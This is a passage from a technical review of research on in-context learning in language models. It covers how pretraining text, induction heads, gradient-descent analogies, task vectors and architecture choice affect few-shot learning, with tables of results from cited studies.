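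The paired phrases were 343 tokens apart on average. Muckatira and colleagues' filter cut documents into short pieces, so it probably separated many of these pairs.

### Is exact repetition enough?

Some parallel structures are exact repeats, which a model can predict by copying. Chen and colleagues left intact the pairs that ended in the same two tokens, and damaging the others still lowered accuracy by 37.9%, so phrases that share a template but differ in wording also matter.

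Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, avoided the problem of unlearning by training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch. They used ordinary text but left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a two-token sequence that had already appeared in the context. This excluded 31.7% of tokens and removed much of the reward for copying. The model was far worse than an ordinary one at completing repeated random sequences.

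It could still learn from a few examples. On 34 tasks with answers that usually had to come from the model's own knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, it scored 19.5% with five demonstrations, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the demonstrations had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. These averages come from one main training run per model, but a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

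Repetition does strongly affect copying itself. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found no induction heads when only 30% of the text chunks contained a repeated token pair, or when the context window was 16 tokens or shorter. Batch size and context length predicted when the heads appeared, but model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, did not. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, made the heads form earlier in Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters by duplicating influential passages, many of them repetitive LaTeX or XML code. Removing these passages delayed the heads, but the heads eventually reached similar strength. Chen, Luo and Pan also report that in-context learning rose and fell with the heads.

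That last finding seems to contradict Şahin and colleagues' results. The difference in model size may explain this, because Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more for few-shot accuracy in very small models than in models with more than a billion parameters.

### Which corpora work

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared whole sources of text in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*. They trained separate 1.3-billion-parameter models on different parts of the corpus behind HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart of GPT-3. All the models used the same vocabulary and number of training steps. The table shows accuracy on film reviews and F1 on news topics, with 0 and 70 demonstrations.

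| Training text | Reviews, 0 | Reviews, 70 | Topics, 0 | Topics, 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 61.7 | 84.6 | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| Blogs | 75.3 | 83.5 | 49.3 | 60.7 |
| Online communities | 69.4 | 57.8 | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| News | 55.0 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 14.4 |
| Questions and answers | 65.4 | 54.7 | 36.1 | 9.2 |
| Communities plus questions and answers | 59.3 | 76.4 | 45.4 | 57.0 |

Demonstrations helped some models and made others of the same size much worse, depending on their training text. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference. When Shin and colleagues cut each source to 27 billion tokens, the model trained on blogs still scored 80.3% on reviews with demonstrations, while the models trained on community and news text scored close to chance. The relevance of the text to the task doesn't explain it either, since the news model did badly on news topics when given demonstrations.

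Two sources that failed separately could succeed together, as the last row shows. Shin and colleagues suggest that a mixture trains a model on a wider range of prediction tasks. But a model trained on a mixture of community posts and news still failed.

The models' loss also predicted few-shot ability poorly. The community model had the second-lowest perplexity of the single-source models on a mixed test set, but it could not use demonstrations. A developer choosing a corpus by perplexity alone would have ranked that model's corpus above sources that gave better few-shot results.

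These results show that size isn't the whole explanation and that some models far below 100 billion parameters gain a lot from demonstrations. They don't show what is special about blogs, but Chen and colleagues' detector could help by measuring whether the Korean blogs contain more parallel structures than the community posts. Some of the failures may also reflect label bias, since 70 labelled examples could pull a model towards one answer. Zhao and colleagues' "N/A" correction would test that.

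The study also doesn't show whether a larger model could learn from the sources that failed, because its comparison with a 6.9-billion-parameter model used only the full mixture. Yang and colleagues' copying test showed that a large model doesn't necessarily use its prompt well, but greater size might still let a model learn from rarer patterns.

### Passages that help a finished model

*Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* searched 2.5 million passages from the pretraining corpus of OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. It looked for passages that would change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on few-shot prompts. Training on fewer than 2,000 such passages was enough to improve few-shot accuracy. After training on passages selected for spam detection, the model scored 64.7% on that task with demonstrations, compared with 46.6%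 after training on random passages. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the study reports the best of up to five rounds of selection.

The selected passages were no closer in subject to the test tasks than random ones. They contained more rare words, which fits Chan and colleagues' results with rare characters. Surprisingly, distant context helped less than usual in predicting the next word in them. The study suggests that these passages contain distracting material, so a model has to learn which earlier parts matter, as it does when a prompt contains examples of several classes.

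This seems to conflict with the importance of parallel structures, where an earlier phrase does help predict a later one, but the two studies examined different things. OPT could already learn from demonstrations, and difficult passages may improve that ability without being able to create it. The link to rare words and distracting context is also only a correlation, because the OPT study did not change those properties and retrain the model.

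### Longer contexts can weaken stored knowledge

If models need practice using earlier text, longer training windows should help, since they contain more of it. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* tested this by training models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters with windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Every model trained on 10 billion tokens from long Project Gutenberg books, so only the window length differed between models of the same size.

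Performance peaked at a middle context length at all four sizes. Scores on language-understanding and multiple-choice questions were highest with windows of about 2,048 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192. When the researchers kept the sequences long but removed the distant context, both the gain and the later decline disappeared. They argue that storing information in its weights helps a model less when it has plenty of useful context.

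These pretraining tests were all zero-shot, so they can't show whether few-shot learning also peaks. It might keep improving as stored knowledge gets worse. Long books also differ from collections of short tasks, so a longer window doesn't necessarily give the model more practice with repeated tasks.

The fine-tuning experiments address the question more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in four subjects, each question preceded by eight documents. Depending on the version, none, four or all eight documents came from the question's own subject. Models trained with more same-subject documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or were missing. At every size, helpful context during training had taught the models to rely on the prompt.

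Much smaller models can learn the same habit. The researchers trained models of 0.3 to 7.5 million parameters on four artificial tasks, varying the number of demonstrations in each training sequence. On simple bit and string operations, but not on modular arithmetic, more demonstrations in training made the models more likely to follow a wrong rule shown in the prompt. The researchers argue that models rely on demonstrations when this is easier than learning the rule. Text that teaches few-shot learning may therefore need tasks whose rules are hard to store in a model's weights but easy to infer from examples.

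### A matched pair of simplified corpora

To settle whether size or text held back the models trained on simplified language, researchers could train them on two corpora made of the same sentences in a different arrangement. A document in the first corpus would apply one pattern to several things:

```
Lily has a cat. The cat says meow.
Tom has a dog. The dog says woof.
Ben has a duck. The duck says quack.
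```

The second corpus would place these three lines in different documents, among lines that follow other patterns. The two corpora would then have the same size, vocabulary and word frequencies. Each document in both corpora should stay on one subject, such as life on a farm, because otherwise the second corpus would also be less coherent.

Researchers would train models of perhaps 10 million to 1 billion parameters on each corpus, with several random seeds. They would then test the models on new tasks with 0 to 32 labelled demonstrations, including versions with random and made-up labels. Neither corpus should contain lists of labelled examples, because a model trained on them could succeed by recognising the format.

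If only size matters, models should start to benefit from demonstrations at the same size with either corpus. If only text matters, even the smallest models trained on the first corpus should benefit, and even the largest trained on the second should not. If a model needs both, the difference between the corpora should appear only above a certain size.

Sabry and Belz (2025) came close to this design in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with and without added snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice. All versions of a given size used the same amount of computation. The snippets increased the activity of induction heads in the smaller models but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best version with snippets scored within 0.3 points of the model trained without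 them at every size. On 19 simpler tasks with ten demonstrations, the model trained without snippets was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

This is further evidence that practice in exact copying is not enough. It is weaker evidence about repeated tasks, because random tokens have no template that applies to new words. The ordinary text also contained many natural patterns, and the snippets replaced some of that text. Adding repeated tasks to simplified text with few such patterns could have a much larger effect.

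## Does the same behaviour mean the same computation?

A testbed can reproduce a language model's behaviour and still compute it differently. For example, both gradient descent and least squares can find the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (2, 4). Gradient descent starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the error. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, it moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and gradually approaches 2. Least squares computes 2 directly. Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell which method produced it. If a small transformer used one method and a language model used the other, an explanation of how the small transformer works would not apply to the language model.

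To look for a computation shared by a testbed model and a full language model, researchers can check whether both hold the same information at the same stage. However, a model may hold information that it never uses. Researchers can also replace an internal state in each model and see whether the answers change in the same way. The best evidence is a prediction from the testbed that turns out to be true of the language model, especially if nobody would have expected it otherwise.

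### Gradient descent inside a prompt

Several groups have proposed that transformers learn from demonstrations by gradient descent, without changing their weights. As Shen and colleagues describe it, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) chose weights by hand that make one attention layer carry out one step. For linear regression, a step of size η from a weight vector of zero gives

```
w = η (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + …)

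prediction = w · x = η [ y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … ]
```

The second line also describes a simple form of attention. The layer compares the new input x with each earlier input, then adds up the earlier outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to x. For the pairs above and a new input of 3, it computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, the same prediction that a slope of 1 gives. The match is exact only for linear attention, which leaves out a normalising step that ordinary transformers use.

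Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found another construction and reported that small transformers trained on regression behave like gradient descent, while larger ones behave like least squares. Damai Dai and colleagues (2023) went further and claimed that pretrained language models learn from demonstrations by implicit fine-tuning.

Shen and colleagues object that the constructions show only that suitable weights exist, not that training on text finds them. The regression models don't show this either, because they were trained directly on the task. Two of the hand-built attention matrices are also much sparser than LLaMA's. At the vector size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of their entries would have to be zero. This second objection is weaker, because a model could do the same calculation in different coordinates, where few entries would be zero.

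They also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. When they put eight news-topic demonstrations into the prompt in ten different orders, the output probabilities varied. Gradient descent on all eight at once doesn't depend on order, and the outputs of two common variants varied less than those from the prompts. This rules out an exact equivalence, but it is weaker evidence against an approximate one. A language model reads from left to right, so even a rough version of gradient descent inside it would probably depend on order.

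Another test compared the ten most probable next tokens from LLaMA, given one to eight demonstrations in its prompt, with those from copies fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. The outputs differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning only the part of one layer where the constructions place the hidden learner did not eliminate this difference.

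This measure may be too strict, since it often fails to match gradient descent even with itself. When Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned copies that differed in learning rate and amount of training, most pairs also had little overlap. The fine-tuned copies had also made 200 passes over at most eight examples, which can cause overfitting, whereas the constructions describe a few steps. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

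### Do models learn more from surprising examples?

*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) is the most direct published reply, but it tests a weaker claim. Gradient descent makes bigger changes when the error is larger, so in the line-fitting example the steps shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 as the error falls. The paper looks for the same pattern in pretrained models.

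Zhou and colleagues borrowed their test from psycholinguistics. People tend to repeat a sentence structure they have just met, such as "gave Bob a book" (the double-object form) or "gave a book to Bob" (the prepositional form). A structure that is unusual for its verb has a stronger influence, and psycholinguists have argued that only learning from errors can explain this. They placed one such sentence before another that shared no words with it, and measured how probable the prepositional form became in the second. They then fitted a line relating this probability to how strongly the first sentence's verb prefers the prepositional form.

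Learning from errors predicts a negative slope in both cases. A verb that usually takes the prepositional form is unsurprising in a prepositional sentence, so the sentence should raise the probability of that form less. The same verb is surprising in a double-object sentence, which should therefore lower the probability more. As a check, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on single sentences, and both slopes were negative. The table gives the slopes for ordinary prompting, with 95% intervals, for sentences whose recipient is a pronoun.

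| Model | After a prepositional sentence | After a double-object sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 (−0.043 to 0.065) | −0.037 (−0.090 to 0.015) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −0.020 (−0.067 to 0.026) | −0.086 (−0.126 to −0.045) |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.059 (−0.113 to −0.005) | −0.099 (−0.134 to −0.063) |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078 (−0.121 to −0.035) | −0.078 (−0.114 to −0.043) |

The pattern was absent in GPT-2, partial in Llama 2 and clear in GPT-3. For sentences without pronouns, every interval included zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more sentences with pronouns in training.

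These results support some form of learning from errors in larger models, but not gradient descent in particular, because a Bayesian learner also updates its estimate more after a less expected observation. Suppose it starts with a 90% estimate for one structure and is as confident as if it had seen ten sentences. Seeing that structure raises the estimate to 91%, while seeing the alternative lowers it to 82%. The experiment also covers only one choice between two sentence forms, which is very different from a prompt of labelled examples.

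GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern, which is a problem for testbeds. GPT-2 large has about 700 million parameters, far more than the transformers that seem to run gradient descent on regression. So a small model trained on regression may be doing something that a text-trained model of the same size doesn't.

A different reply makes the equivalence exact but gives up much of its content. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that removing the context and changing the weights just after an attention layer can leave the output the same. If the attention output without the context is a vector a, and the context changes it by δ, the required change to the weight matrix W is

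```
change in W = W δ aᵀ / |a|²
```

For example, suppose a is a single number, 3, and the context raises it to 4. If the next layer's weight is 2, the layer computes 8. Without the context, a weight of 8/3 would also give 8.

This identity holds for any weights, even those of an untrained network, so it can't show that a model has learned to learn. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss. As evidence that the changes amount to learning, they report that the changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning. But they measured this in a transformer trained on linear regression, so Shen and colleagues' objection applies here too.

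### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Interventions allow a closer comparison between testbeds and real models. Take the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →". Hendel and colleagues (2023) saved a language model's internal state at the last arrow, which they called a task vector, and inserted it at the arrow of a prompt with no examples, such as "big →". The model could then perform the task. Todd and colleagues (2023) found similar states and called them function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt used the same term for the attention heads they disabled.

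Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-13B on tasks involving facts, translation, grammar and simple operations. When the prompt contained no demonstrations, inserting a task vector raised the model's average accuracy from 10% to 72%.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, also looked for task vectors, in small transformers trained from scratch. (They are a different group from the one that tested copying and composing.) In a three-layer model trained on regression with six-number inputs, inserting a vector gave a squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The full prompt gave a somewhat lower error. The states for different tasks began to form separate clusters after the second layer.

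Such vectors formed without special training only under certain conditions:

- **Prompt format.** Inputs and outputs had to alternate with nothing between them. With an arrow between them, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, Yang and colleagues found no trace of a task vector.
- **Depth.** Models with three to five layers gave the clearest vectors, on problems with four to seven input numbers. In an eight-layer model, the inserted vector was nearly useless.
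- **Number of examples.** The vector was clearest just before the error stopped falling. With more examples, the information spread out.

The result for arrows is the opposite of that in language models. Yang and colleagues suggest that an arrow's meaning in ordinary text makes it a natural place to summarise the task, while in regression it is only a spare position. If so, both kinds of model form task vectors, but for partly different reasons.

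To strengthen the vectors, Yang and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

```
loss = error with the demonstrations
     + error with only the inserted task vector
```

In eight-layer models, the inserted vector then worked about as well as the full prompt if it came from a middle or late layer. Ordinary in-context learning stayed about as good, and performance on some unfamiliar kinds of prompt improved.

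They applied the same method to GINC and to RegBench, the corpus of random automata. GINC documents contain no input-output pairs, so they inserted dashes at random places in the text and trained the model to store the concept at the dashes. This improved in-context learning on GINC, including when each output in the prompt had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random token, a mild version of the random-label test that Xie and colleagues left out. On RegBench, in-context learning improved slightly and the inserted vector worked much better.

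These models are poor evidence about pretraining because they were trained to resemble a language model in one respect, using an added loss that pretraining doesn't include. The added loss also used additional text from the same HMM or automaton, so the gains may come partly from extra training.

### A prediction tested in Llama

Dong and colleagues went from a testbed to a prediction. They studied transformers with linear attention, trained on regression prompts with an arrow between each input and output. They showed mathematically that good solutions can store a weighted sum of the demonstrations at each arrow, so an inserted task vector should act like a single demonstration. (This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' failure to find task vectors at arrows, perhaps because the two groups used different kinds of attention and treated position differently.)

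A single demonstration with input u and output v can support only a limited prediction:

```
prediction = v (u · x)
```

The result lies along v for every input x. If the task runs both ways, so that x must give y and y must give x, then both answers lie along v, and y is some multiple c of x. Applying the rule twice must return x, so c² = 1. The rule can therefore only copy its input or reverse its sign.

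Dong and colleagues built such two-way tasks for Llama-7B, for example converting lowercase letters to uppercase and vice versa. The table shows accuracy in percent when ten demonstrations are used either as a prompt or to make the vector.

| Task | One way, prompt | One way, vector | Both ways, prompt | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letters and capitals | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
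| English and Italian | 84 | 78 | 70 | 47 |
| Singular and plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| Present and past tense | 98 | 91 | 52 | 33 |
| Copying | – | – | 100 | 98 |
| Opposites | – | – | 83 | 73 |

The vector did poorly on two-way tasks except copying and opposites, which most closely match the two cases the theory allows. Its failure on letters is the clearest evidence, because the full prompt still worked perfectly there. Its failure on the past tense is weaker evidence, because the prompt itself did badly.

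This is a rare case of a testbed predicting a previously unknown weakness in a real model. But the theory can't be literally true of Llama. If every prediction lay along v, the vector could not produce "A" for "a" and "B" for "b", yet it was right 91% of the time. Llama must be supplying the letters from its own weights while the vector indicates the operation. A simpler explanation for the two-way failure could then be that a vector can indicate "make it uppercase" or "make it lowercase" but not both.

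Even in real models, task vectors don't capture everything that demonstrations do. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) made similar vectors from sentences in the two structures and added them to Llama models. In Llama-2-13B, vectors from layer 15 onwards made the model favour the structure they came from. But the vectors didn't reproduce the effect of surprise, and the slope that should have been negative was positive.

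The vectors did contain information about how unexpected the structure was, and editing that information changed the model's preferences in the predicted way. Adding an unedited vector did not by itself make the model use that information. Zhou, McCoy and Frank took their vectors only from the position of the verb, so other positions might carry the missing part. Still, a testbed could reproduce task vectors exactly without reproducing how strongly a model reacts to each example.

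### Which architectures learn best?

A testbed that captures the right computation should also predict which architectures learn well in context. On GINC, with the smallest vocabulary and 64 examples of length 10, Xie and colleagues' LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy and their 16-layer transformer 84.7%. Yet the language models known for few-shot learning are mostly transformers, though the comparison is not quite fair because transformers are also easier to train at large scale.

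Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, compared 13 architectures under more equal conditions. They trained small models on looking up pairs, linear regression, sorting points into clusters, and Chan and colleagues' task with handwritten characters. They also trained models of about 33 million parameters on TinyStories. All 13 could learn the first three tasks in context in their easiest form, so attention is not strictly necessary. The harder versions separated them, and the order of transformers and LSTMs depended on the test:

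| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GINC | LSTM ahead |
| Regression, 31 examples | Transformers ahead, level with a standard statistical method |
| Regression, prompts much longer than in training | Transformers deteriorate quickly, LSTM competitive |
| New handwritten characters, average run | Transformers ahead when most training sequences are bursty |
| TinyStories, gain from a longer context | Transformers ahead |

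The average run matters because recurrent networks sometimes did well with lucky settings. In their best runs, they learned the characters in context, which Chan and colleagues had never seen recurrent networks do.

Lee and colleagues' artificial tasks broadly predicted how the architectures would rank on TinyStories. The transformers and Mamba were among the best on the artificial tasks and gained the most from context in the stories. The details matched less well. RetNet was among the best at regression but learned the characters in context in only 2 of 108 runs.

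Lee and colleagues measured in-context learning on TinyStories by how much the loss fell between early and late tokens, which is a poor guide to few-shot learning. They therefore also gave the TinyStories models a small few-shot test with labelled examples, such as a child hurting her knee and being "sad". This test fills a gap noted earlier. Accuracy rose with the first few examples and soon levelled off in nearly every architecture. Lee and colleagues think the models had learned only to expect one of the two label words, not how to choose between them.

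When Lee and colleagues swapped the labels "happy" and "sad", most of the models failed, as small models trained on ordinary text also do. Hyena, an architecture without attention, was the exception and improved as the number of examples per label rose to five. With normal labels, however, its accuracy peaked early and then fell, and they could not reconcile the two results. The test therefore gives no clear ranking of the models to compare with their results on the artificial tasks.

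Evidence from ordinary text is mixed on whether testbed rankings of architectures carry over. Zhou, Frank and McCoy found a tendency to repeat sentence structures in all their transformer language models but not in their LSTMs, which fits the ranking from regression better than the one from GINC. But on web text, Akyürek and colleagues found that three architectures ranked in the reverse of their RegBench order. A testbed's ranking may be reliable for large differences between architecture families but not for choosing among the better designs.

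The rankings probably differ because the tasks use earlier input differently. A model can predict an HMM by keeping a running estimate of the hidden state and updating it with each symbol, which suits a recurrent network. Regression and looking up pairs require access to particular earlier examples, which suits attention. Dherin and colleagues found that the implicit weight changes in a recurrent network did not converge as a regression prompt grew, and proposed this as the reason such networks learn poorly in context. The LSTM's lead on GINC suggests that this explanation applies only to some tasks.
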